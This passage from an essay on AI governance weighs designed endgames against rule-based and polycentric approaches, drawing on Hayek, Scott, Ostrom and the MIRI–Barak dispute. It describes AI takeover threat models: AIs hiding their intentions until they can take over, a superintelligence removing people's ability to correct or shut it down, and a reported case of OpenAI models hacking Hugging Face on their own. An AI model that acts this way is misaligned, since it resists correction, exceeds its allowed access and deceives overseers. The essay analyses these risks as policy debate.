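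Somebody still has to tell black from dark grey in advance, and Toner doesn't explain how. She says she has no real solutions, though she thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits fit Postrel's ideas about good rules. She also favours building technologies that protect people from other technologies, and she supports open models, with some caution about releasing the most capable ones. On misuse, she has written about "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a leading model and its spreading widely. Society could use that time to prepare, but it is short because the best open models are only about three to seven months behind the leading ones.

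### When the rules keep changing

One respondent agreed with much of Toner's essay but thought it underrated how much dynamism depends on stability. People keep agreements partly because they expect to go on dealing with each other on similar terms. If technology keeps changing what each side can gain, they have less reason to do so.

A small example shows why. Two AI companies promise to let each other test new models before release. Each earns 3 a year while both keep the promise and 1 a year after it breaks down, but a company that cheats first earns 5 that year. If p is the chance that the agreement's terms still make sense the following year, and nothing counts after they stop making sense, then

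value of keeping the promise = 3/(1 − p)

value of cheating = 5 + p/(1 − p)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating if p, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5. When p is 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. When p is 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7. So a company that expects AI to overturn the terms within a year or so may break an agreement that it would have kept in a slower industry.

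The respondent drew on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which argued that change can come too fast for people and institutions to adapt. Toffler also wrote that refusing to plan imposes values on the future, just as planning does. The respondent therefore distinguished building more houses and power lines, which changes life in fairly predictable ways, from building AI smarter than people. They thought society should make an active, collective choice about building such AI.

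The respondent didn't want this choice to lead to more technocratic planning, but didn't explain who would make it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Enforcing a decision not to build something requires inspectors of some kind. The argument is also a better case for slowing down than for a detailed plan, because plans also go out of date faster when the rules keep changing.

### Are the AI companies the planners?

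The political scientist Henry Farrell, who writes the newsletter Programmable Mutter, finds high modernism in the technology companies themselves. He compares them to 1960s officials who planned cities for "abstract citizens". One of his examples is a memo by the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth, which treated connecting people as good in itself. Facebook could count connections much more easily than it could tell whether they helped anyone, and it built its product around what it could count.

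Scott would probably have agreed with Farrell. He wrote in *Seeing Like a State* that global capitalism may now be the most powerful force making places alike, and that states sometimes protect local variety from it. Long-distance markets need standard categories as much as tax offices do. Farrell mentions the historian William Cronon's work on Chicago, where grain merchants in the 1850s began sorting wheat into a few standard classes. Elevator owners could then mix many farmers' wheat in one bin, and traders could buy it without seeing it, but a farmer whose wheat was a little better than its class required got nothing extra.

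A business, however, has to make a profit from its simplifications. Scott describes a huge industrial wheat farm that Thomas Campbell started in Montana in 1918 with money from the Morgan bank. It did badly, and the investors got out within a few years, whereas Stalin's officials could keep their farms going for decades. But profit is a poor safeguard when the damage comes late. A private owner of the Prussian spruce forests would also have made money for eighty years.

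AI companies do some of what planners do. They decide which questions a model will refuse and who may use the most capable versions, and a change to one model can reach many millions of people overnight. *The Open Society and its AI* (2024) argues that the big technology companies have undermined the institutions that an open society, in Popper's sense, relies on to control them. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that people should ask less about whether ChatGPT is useful and more about whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society.

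But the companies meet only some of Scott's conditions for disaster. They have grand ambitions and collect a great deal of simplified information about people, but they can't force anyone to use their products, and customers can still switch to a rival. As long as that is true, they are closer to Hayek's picture of many people making separate plans. Hayek would worry more about a company that got far ahead of its rivals or shared its power with a government. Thierer's R Street Institute essay gives an example of the second danger, in which the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with a stake in an AI company could pressure it to change its models' answers.

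Farrell leaves open whether language models will make the problems Scott describes better or worse. Unlike a bureaucracy, they don't work by explicit rules, but they don't have a craftsman's experience either. A model might take into account details of someone's life that an official form has no box for. But if it then rejected that person's loan application, there would be no written rule to challenge.

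### Which proposals does the charge fit?

The accusation of planning best fits a single world AGI project, in which a small group would choose the research and nobody outside could try something else. It also fits much of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because Sanders and Casar want a federal body to review advanced models, which is the kind of permission Postrel objects to. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), saying it is contradictory to want to restrict AI and also to fund public programmes from its profits. But a government could tax existing AI while banning superintelligence. The ban's aim also includes no blueprint for society, so the charge of planning is less fair than the charge of authoritarianism, which applies to the bill's prison terms and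 open-ended pause.

Licensing falls in between. A licence that any developer could get by passing published tests would require much less foresight from officials than one granted at their discretion. Both kinds would favour big companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests, so Howard's objection would remain even if Thierer's became weaker.

The charge of technocratic planning largely doesn't apply to disclosure rules. Howard and Toner both support such rules, which partly remedy the ignorance that Thierer complains about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that regulators can learn from the Act's mandatory reports of serious incidents about dangers they would not have known to look for. But the Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, such as a death or the disruption of vital infrastructure. On a strict reading,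 a company might not have to report a model that escaped its controls but did no damage.

Calling technical safety research planning makes little sense, because researchers in different laboratories back rival methods and others can show when they are wrong. Such research would start to resemble planning if one funder set the agenda for everyone, or if only AI companies' own staff could study the best models. Konwinski thinks the second is already happening. Companies could address that without a new law by giving outside researchers full access to their models and letting them publish what they find.

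## What do defenders of designed endgames answer?

Krier, Thierer and Andreessen all want people to learn about AI by trying things and fixing what goes wrong. Most people who want a designed endgame agree that people usually learn this way. Their best reply is that it works only when somebody is still able to fix the mistake, and that a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to.

### Only one try

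MIRI argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in weaker, safer systems, so researchers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky gives a longer version, which draws partly on examples from space probes, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

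NASA's engineers knew they could never repair the Viking 1 lander by hand, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after it had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact. MIRI thinks a misaligned superintelligence would deliberately remove people's ability to correct it, because an AI is less likely to achieve almost any aim if people retrain it or switch it off.

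The Mars Observer cost $813 million and took eight years to prepare. NASA had worked with earlier probes, had test chambers on Earth and understood the physics very well, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce the conditions of that flight. Yudkowsky adds that AI companies understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe.

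Researchers can safely experiment only on AIs that are too weak to take over, and such an AI has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky compares such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, replies in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that this draws too sharp a line between safe and dangerous AI. He argues that capabilities have grown continuously, that AI passes the human level in different skills at different times, and that people can use each generation of AI to defend themselves and to study the next. In the discussion below his review, Barak imagines an AI called Bob that starts as an intern, becomes a manager and eventually runs a town, then a province. If Bob turned treacherous without any warning, every earlier Bob must have hidden its intentions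 perfectly while making mistakes at ordinary work. Barak thinks people would more likely see a series of growing failures. People might ignore those failures, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Yudkowsky answers that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between a failure people can learn from and one that "kills the observer". His example in *Irretrievability* is the Maginot Line, the forts France built along its border after the First World War. The Germans came through the Ardennes forest in 1940 one battalion after another, but once France saw the first battalion, it had no time to extend the forts. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares say their case doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability.

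The dispute depends on whether AIs can hide their intentions before they can take over. One of Barak's readers described a case where AIs can reliably hide their intentions once they reach capability level X, but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, which get caught partly because they are bad at scheming, and would have to hope that what they learned still applied at Y. If Y comes before X, people would probably see clumsy takeover attempts first, much as Barak expects. Nobody knows which will come first. A reader of *Irretrievability* objected that the disagreement is about how much the lessons from weak AIs apply to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's examples can't settle this. That seems correct, because his space probe examples show that careful testing can fail, but not how often it would fail with AI.

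Gradual progress can also be fast. Barak assumed that the length of task an AI can finish would roughly quadruple every year. At that rate, AI would take nearly three years to get from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take a year. If the length doubles every three and a half months, as METR later estimated, AI would take about 20 months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long expected gradual progress and thought people could learn a lot from earlier systems, is now worried about this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

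In the first-try argument, defenders of designed endgames use James Scott's advice against the people who usually cite him. Scott told planners to take small steps and to prefer changes that are easy to undo. A company racing to superintelligence may take small steps, since each model is only somewhat better than the last, but at some point it takes one that nobody can undo.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker support for a designed endgame, because his own examples are detailed plans that experts spent years on. If NASA could lose a probe after eight years of preparation, ten years of preparation under Plan A might not be enough for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this. He thinks good engineers in such fields succeed largely by refusing projects they don't understand well enough, and that nobody wise would build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. So his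 argument supports waiting much more than it supports any particular design for what comes afterwards.

### When nobody steers

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the view, common among critics of planning, that having no plan is the neutral choice. He writes that "either humans can collectively steer the future, or they can't". If neither governments nor private groups steer it, he expects competition among AIs to decide the outcome. Businesses that let AIs make their decisions would beat those that didn't, so the AIs could end up in charge without deceiving or attacking anyone.

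Scott Alexander made an older and more general version of this argument in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Moloch, a god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, is Alexander's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off although nobody wants it to. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who turns his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others see this and do the same, until nobody earns anything.

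Alexander thought physical limits, spare resources, and the need for firms and governments to keep people reasonably content had helped stop such traps from ruining everything. He expected technology to weaken these protections. AI could do so directly, because a company that no longer needs workers has less reason to care whether they are healthy or can read.

His remedy was a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values and enough power to end destructive competition everywhere. Such a singleton would be about as complete a designed endgame as anyone could propose. The fish farmers need much less, though. They could agree to run their filters and pay somebody to check the filters, without agreeing on anything else about the lake's future.

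Mowshowitz concedes that a mostly hands-off approach has served people very well so far, though he says even that took a good deal of steering. His choice between steering and not steering leaves out much of what people do. Courts, elections and customers all influence companies without sharing an aim. They may keep working as AI improves, but they depend on people being able to reverse decisions. A hospital that let an AI run its wards could reverse that decision if patients suffered, but this would be much harder if the staff who used to run the wards had left and every other hospital depended on the same system.

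Delay has risks too, as Alexander admits in his introduction to Plan A on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that preventing technological progress has historically been "one of the worst possible bets". While people wait, they remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might help to prevent. Over the next five years, he worries about these much less than about AI. But with each year of delay the danger from AI should fall, while the chance that one of the other disasters has already happened rises, so eventually waiting would do more harm than good. Alexander guesses that this point is decades away, not centuries. He may be right, but a critic who thinks AI is less dangerous would put it much sooner.

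Mowshowitz has a stronger argument about emergencies. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to order months of lockdown or hand out trillions of dollars in cash. He thinks more planning that month and the next would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have called the planners crazy. Officials who have no good tools in a crisis still act, with whatever they have. This is a good reason to work out several responses in advance, which Krier also accepts, but a weaker reason to settle on one ending, because an AI emergency will probably involve something the plan didn't foresee.

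### Who pays for a mistake?

Markets make good use of scattered knowledge partly because people who guess wrong lose their own money. Maxwell Tabarrok takes this quite far with a rule of thumb, reported by Mowshowitz, that something probably doesn't matter much if nobody will pay for it. Tabarrok allows for externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a deal. Mowshowitz replies that when an externality explains why nobody pays, the lack of demand is very weak evidence that the thing is unimportant.

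When the risk is a shared catastrophe, a company can stand to lose far less than the world does. Suppose a company can earn an extra $50 billion by launching a new AI now instead of spending another year on safety. Launching now adds a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth.

| | Gain from launching now | Expected loss | Result |
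|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $50 billion | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | $40 billion better off |
| The world | $50 billion | 1% of $100 trillion = $1 trillion | $950 billion worse off |

The company benefits from launching whenever the added risk is below 5 per cent ($50 billion divided by $1 trillion), but the world benefits only if the risk is below 0.05 per cent. The company therefore takes up to a hundred times too much risk, even though it knows the risk exactly and nobody in the example is malicious.

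The company's customers also gain from an early launch, and Andreessen would point to the patients it could save. If the world gains $500 billion instead of $50 billion, it should accept a risk of up to 0.5 per cent, which is still only a tenth of the risk the company would accept.

A stronger objection is that the company's executives would die in a catastrophe too. This gives them a reason to be careful that the owner of a polluting factory may not have. But they are risking their own lives for a chance at great wealth or fame, and also risking the lives of eight billion other people who have no say. Executives can also honestly misjudge the danger. If ten companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating it, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one does and goes ahead. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

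Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI companies should pay for the harm they cause when they are careless, but denies that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because "the incentives do not line up". Courts could not collect $100 trillion in damages from a company worth $1 trillion, and they would not exist after human extinction.

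Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom", but he also believes competition can drive a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably helps spread practices that job applicants can see and care about. Mowshowitz worries that some applicants may only be saying what they think Anthropic wants to hear, and that a company that leads by example also speeds up the AI race.

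In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that prices fail when the use of property harms people other than its owner, as with factory smoke or some kinds of deforestation. His followers can still reply that regulators also escape the harm their mistakes cause. An official who delays a useful medicine, for example, is rarely blamed for the deaths of people who were waiting for it.

A regulator correcting the company's incentives would also need to know how large the danger is. The government could charge the company for the expected harm, but in this example the right charge is $10 billion if the added risk is one in ten thousand and $10 trillion if it is one in ten. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by at least that much. So the externality argument shows that companies left to themselves will take too much risk, but officials would still have to guess how much to allow.

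### What one company can do alone

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reprinted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to guard the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

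The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the announced delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

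Both descriptions can be right. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead but gain the world less than a week. This is what defenders of coordination mean when they say that restraint by one company achieves little.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones, and Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects more from these waiting periods if companies apply them to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence itself:

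| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one quantitative model with wide margins of error, and its builders already favoured an international deal. But a company that keeps doing research while it delays one training run will lose less time than the delay lasts, and this doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

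Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much less polite about the 14 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei only wanted to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and wrote, "You need to stop the car!"

A reader of StanislavKrym's post explained why one company might reasonably refuse to stop. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds superintelligence first, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 per cent, stopping first makes sense only if doing so has at least a two-in-three chance of persuading the others to join. But every company can believe it is the careful one,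 even though at most one of them is right, and if they all reason this way, they all race.

Staff at AI companies describe the same trap. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Outsiders can't easily check even the six-week delay. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

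Restraint by one side may still do more than gain time. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China raced anyway, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei also wants talks with China, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

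### From slowing down to choosing an ending

Amodei, Lifland and Häggström want very different amounts of delay, but all three could support some agreement to slow down without first agreeing on what should follow superintelligence. Similarly, governments didn't need a shared vision of the chemical industry to sign the Montreal Protocol.

Alexander would object that people can't regulate well unless they know what they are aiming for. He is partly right, because a pause needs a condition for ending it, or governments will end it when they get tired of it. But "researchers can show that the next system is safe" is much less to agree on than who should govern afterwards or how people should share the wealth. Häggström's driver has to know when the fog is thin enough to drive on, but he doesn't need to have chosen a destination. None of these arguments gives a reason to think that anyone already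 knows which endgame is right.

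## Could a plan consist only of rules and many centres of decision?

People who disagree about where AI should lead could still agree on rules for getting there. Hayek thought governments should deal with the knowledge problem by setting rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* he contrasts publishing a highway code with telling each driver which road to take. Whoever writes the code doesn't need to know where anyone is going, and drivers can use what they know about their own journeys.

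In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek explained how a rule differs from a command. A rule is general, people know it in advance, and it binds the government as well as everyone else. A law requiring every developer of a large model to report accidents would be a rule in this sense, while an order telling one company to delay one model would be a command.

Lawmakers can disguise a command as a rule, though. Hayek's example is a German tariff of 1902, which set a special rate for brown or dappled cows that lived at least 300 metres above sea level and spent a month each summer above 800 metres. The tariff named no country, but its drafters plainly had Switzerland in mind. An AI law that applies only above a certain amount of computation and revenue could also be a disguised command if its drafters know exactly which companies it will cover.

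Hayek also thought that many of the best rules had no designer, because judges had worked them out over centuries by settling disputes. AI hasn't existed long enough for that, but courts have begun. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class-action lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law on computer fraud. The plaintiffs argue that the company isn't excused because the models acted on their own. A judge can rule on that argument without any theory of how the AI transition should end, but only after the damage has happened.

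### Cows, wells and the limits of self-government

A state normally enforces Hayek's rules. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who made and enforced many of their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could check this easily, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money.

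Another of her cases looks more like the AI race. By the 1940s, companies and towns near Los Angeles were pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it, and seawater was seeping in. Anyone who pumped less would have left more for the others. The pumpers negotiated cuts under a court's supervision, and their agreement took effect only after the owners of most of the water rights had signed. An official then published how much each of them pumped. Ostrom called such arrangements polycentric, meaning that many independent centres of decision, here the towns, companies, water districts and courts, work under shared rules.

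She found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features. People knew who had a right to the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, punishments started small, and there was an easy way to settle disputes. Governments let the users organise, and large systems contained smaller ones.

Ostrom set limits on how far this evidence applied. Her main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people in a single country, sharing a renewable resource, and she left out situations in which the users could do major harm to outsiders. The leading AI companies are few enough to negotiate as the pumpers did, but they work in rival countries, and a dangerous model could harm billions of people who had no part in the agreement. Starting with small punishments also makes sense only if the first offence is survivable, as it was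 in Törbel, where one extra cow did little damage to the pasture.

Ostrom's work therefore supports agreements between AI companies on matters such as sharing accident reports. It offers much less support for relying on such agreements to prevent a fatal mistake. She later argued that cities and states should start cutting greenhouse gases without waiting for a world treaty, but she didn't deny that global action would also be necessary.

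### Leaving the destination open

The philosopher Robert Nozick applied a similar idea to whole societies. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he doubts that any one society would be best for Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He proposes a framework in which people can found any kind of community, join any that will accept them, and leave when they like, but can't force their way of life on others.

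Nozick's argument is partly about knowledge. He contrasts designing a society from a description with filtering, in which people try many societies and drop the ones that don't work. Filtering requires less foresight, because a community that nobody likes will lose its members. But he accepts that some central authority would have to stop communities from attacking each other and protect people's right to leave. That right is also little protection against a superintelligence, since people can't leave the planet to escape it.

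The philosopher William MacAskill counts Nozick's framework as one possible version of what he calls viatopia. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes viatopia as a halfway stage from which people are likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still get a good education. MacAskill thinks a society could similarly build up wealth, scientific knowledge and ways to avoid war, and keep the risk of catastrophe very low, since these would be useful whatever it later wanted. He thinks it should also keep many futures possible and help people think about their values.

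MacAskill rejects blueprints because people in every generation have been confident about the perfect society and wrong. But he thinks that fixing the most urgent problem first, as Popper recommended, won't be enough when many huge problems arrive at once. People would still have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. Viatopia doesn't clearly settle that either, because he lists both wealth and a low risk of catastrophe without saying how much of one to give up for the other.

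MacAskill's precise definition of a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with even odds of either has an expected value of 50, so it qualifies, though MacAskill surely doesn't want to aim for a 50% chance of extinction. An earlier definition of his, which *why viatopia is important* quotes, is better on this point because it requires that "existential risk is very low".

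### Rules written for AI

Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies*, the book behind Helen Toner's criticism of AI safety, is more specific about what open-ended rules look like. In Postrel's account, good rules do five things:

1. They let people act on what they themselves know.
2. They deal with simple, general-purpose units that people can combine in many ways.
3. They allow people to make lasting promises that others can understand, believe and enforce.
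4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They leave room for people to set up rival systems of more detailed rules.

Toner thinks making AI companies disclose more would help with the first, third and fourth. An outsider who knows how a company tested a model can decide whether to use the model, hold the company to its promises or point out a mistake. She links outside audits to the third and fifth, and openly released models to the first and fourth. She doesn't match any policy to the second, but a permit for AI chips that any company could buy and use for any lawful purpose might fit.

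In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up inventions that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include better air filtering against epidemics and software mathematically proven free of certain flaws. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped people stay free without a strong central power to protect them. If ordinary buildings stopped most airborne viruses, governments would have less reason to watch everyone who might make one.

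Toner likes the approach but can't easily fit it into Postrel's list. Somebody has to pick which inventions to fund, and some inventions are hard to classify, since an AI that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to the software's owner. Better defences against viruses and hackers also might not stop a superintelligence that looks for some other weakness.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage it does. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because many products would then rely on the same model and share its flaws. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

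They sort their policies into four groups. The first three should help however AI turns out:

- protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy
- funding research, training officials and making developers disclose more
- setting up early warnings, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group includes open models and several competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would cautiously go ahead and be ready to change course. They also assumed that AI would transform the economy over decades and that misaligned systems would fail early tests before anyone trusted them with important decisions. The Hugging Face hack is some evidence against the second assumption. According to a New York Times report that Duball describes, OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns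 months earlier, and the company did not carry out appropriate checks. But Hugging Face and its users survived, and people are now trying to learn from what happened, which is roughly how resilience should work.

In their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a system of competing regulators. A government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, so officials wouldn't need to know the best way to test a model. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any whose clients caused too much harm.

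Letting AI companies choose their regulator could work well for frequent harms such as fraud, because the government could compare the regulators' results, but it would work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while another's have a 0.1 per cent chance. After five years, the first would have about a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the second about 99.5 per cent. Officials could hardly tell the two apart by their records, so they would have to judge the regulators' methods after all. AI companies might also prefer whichever regulator scrutinised them least.

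### What governments are trying in late 2026

The American government's approach also includes auditors, but no licences. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord is one page long and that President Trump called it "morally binding". It asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, hire outside evaluators and have a board committee oversee the results.

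The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each must form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards, and should aim to have independent board members meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

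The White House accord concerns procedures and leaves the future of AI open, so Hayek might have liked its form. But a rule needs somebody to enforce it, and Duball found no mechanism for that. Each company will write its own minimum standards and pay its own auditor. An auditor who found a serious problem could tell the board, but no company has promised to stop if that happens. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei called the accord a start, which seems fair. The accord would be closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea if the government licensed the auditors and a law required companies to use them.

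Britain is seeking international agreement before it writes its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its proposed contents as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

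Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reprints a passage about companies using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026) and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

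Incident reporting and safety checks are rules in Hayek's sense, or could be once somebody writes them. The compact's main principle is different because it requires that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This would rule out Plan A's last step, for instance, in which people hand over more power than they could take back. Many people would welcome that, but it fixes part of the outcome as well as the procedure. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as control when an AI writes most of the code and a person approves it.

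### A trigger that everyone could see

Buterin's other proposal, a list of agreed triggers for slowing AI down, avoids some of this vagueness because people can check whether a trigger has been met, such as unemployment passing 25 per cent. But the history of the euro suggests they might not act even when it has.

In 1997 European governments agreed a pact to enforce a budget deficit limit of 3 per cent of national income. Germany had pushed hardest for it. Its finance minister, Theo Waigel, had wanted automatic fines, but France and others insisted that ministers keep some discretion. By 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit, and the European Commission asked the finance ministers to move them a step closer to fines. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers put both cases on hold. The EU's highest court annulled that decision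 in 2004, and the next year governments loosened the pact.

In 2011 the EU tried to strengthen enforcement of its deficit rules by making certain fines take effect unless a large majority of ministers objected. When Spain and Portugal missed their deficit targets five years later, the Commission itself recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

An AI trigger could fail in the same way. Imagine that the United States and China have promised to stop training larger models for a year if unemployment in either country passes 25 per cent. American unemployment then reaches 26 per cent. The president's advisers blame a recession, the AI companies point out that their taxes are paying for unemployment benefits, and officials in both capitals suspect that the other side will cheat. The two governments agree to study the matter for six months. If the length of task an AI can finish doubles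 every three and a half months, it will more than triple in that time. Deficits did not become harder to control nearly that fast while the European ministers delayed.

Unemployment is probably a bad trigger, because it would reach the threshold only after companies had put AI to work across the economy. A trigger based on what models can do would be met sooner, but experts would argue more about whether it had been met.

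Some triggers do work, such as the rules that halt the American stock market. Regulators tightened them after automated trading played a part in a sudden crash in 2010, and trading now stops for fifteen minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020 without anyone having to vote on it. It helps that the exchanges can stop trading themselves and that a short halt does fairly little harm.

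Buterin proposed something similar for AI in January 2025, as a last resort if legal liability proved too weak. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them keep running only if three international bodies signed a new approval every week. One approval would cover every machine in the world, so the bodies couldn't stop one country's computers and spare another's. The scheme fits Hayek's test for a general rule unusually well. The machines would also stop if the bodies failed to agree. But officials determined to ignore a warning could keep signing, and a government that took over one of the bodies could threaten to switch off much of the world's AI.

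### More centres, more chances to fail

Whether independent centres make people safer depends on who suffers from a mistake. If ten towns try ten ways of using AI in schools, one bad idea harms one town and the other nine can learn from it. But if ten laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of building something that kills everyone, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent a year. Each laboratory would have to cut its risk to about 0.1 per cent to bring the total down to the 1 per cent that a single laboratory would pose.

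The ten laboratories might manage some of that by checking one another's work, which a lone laboratory couldn't do. The risk from a lone laboratory might also be much higher than 1 per cent, because nobody outside could correct it. But if the ten are racing, they have less time to check anything. So competition between laboratories helps only if a shared rule that binds all of them keeps them from gaining by skipping the checks. A court held the pumpers near Los Angeles to their rules, but the United States and China have no court that either would obey.

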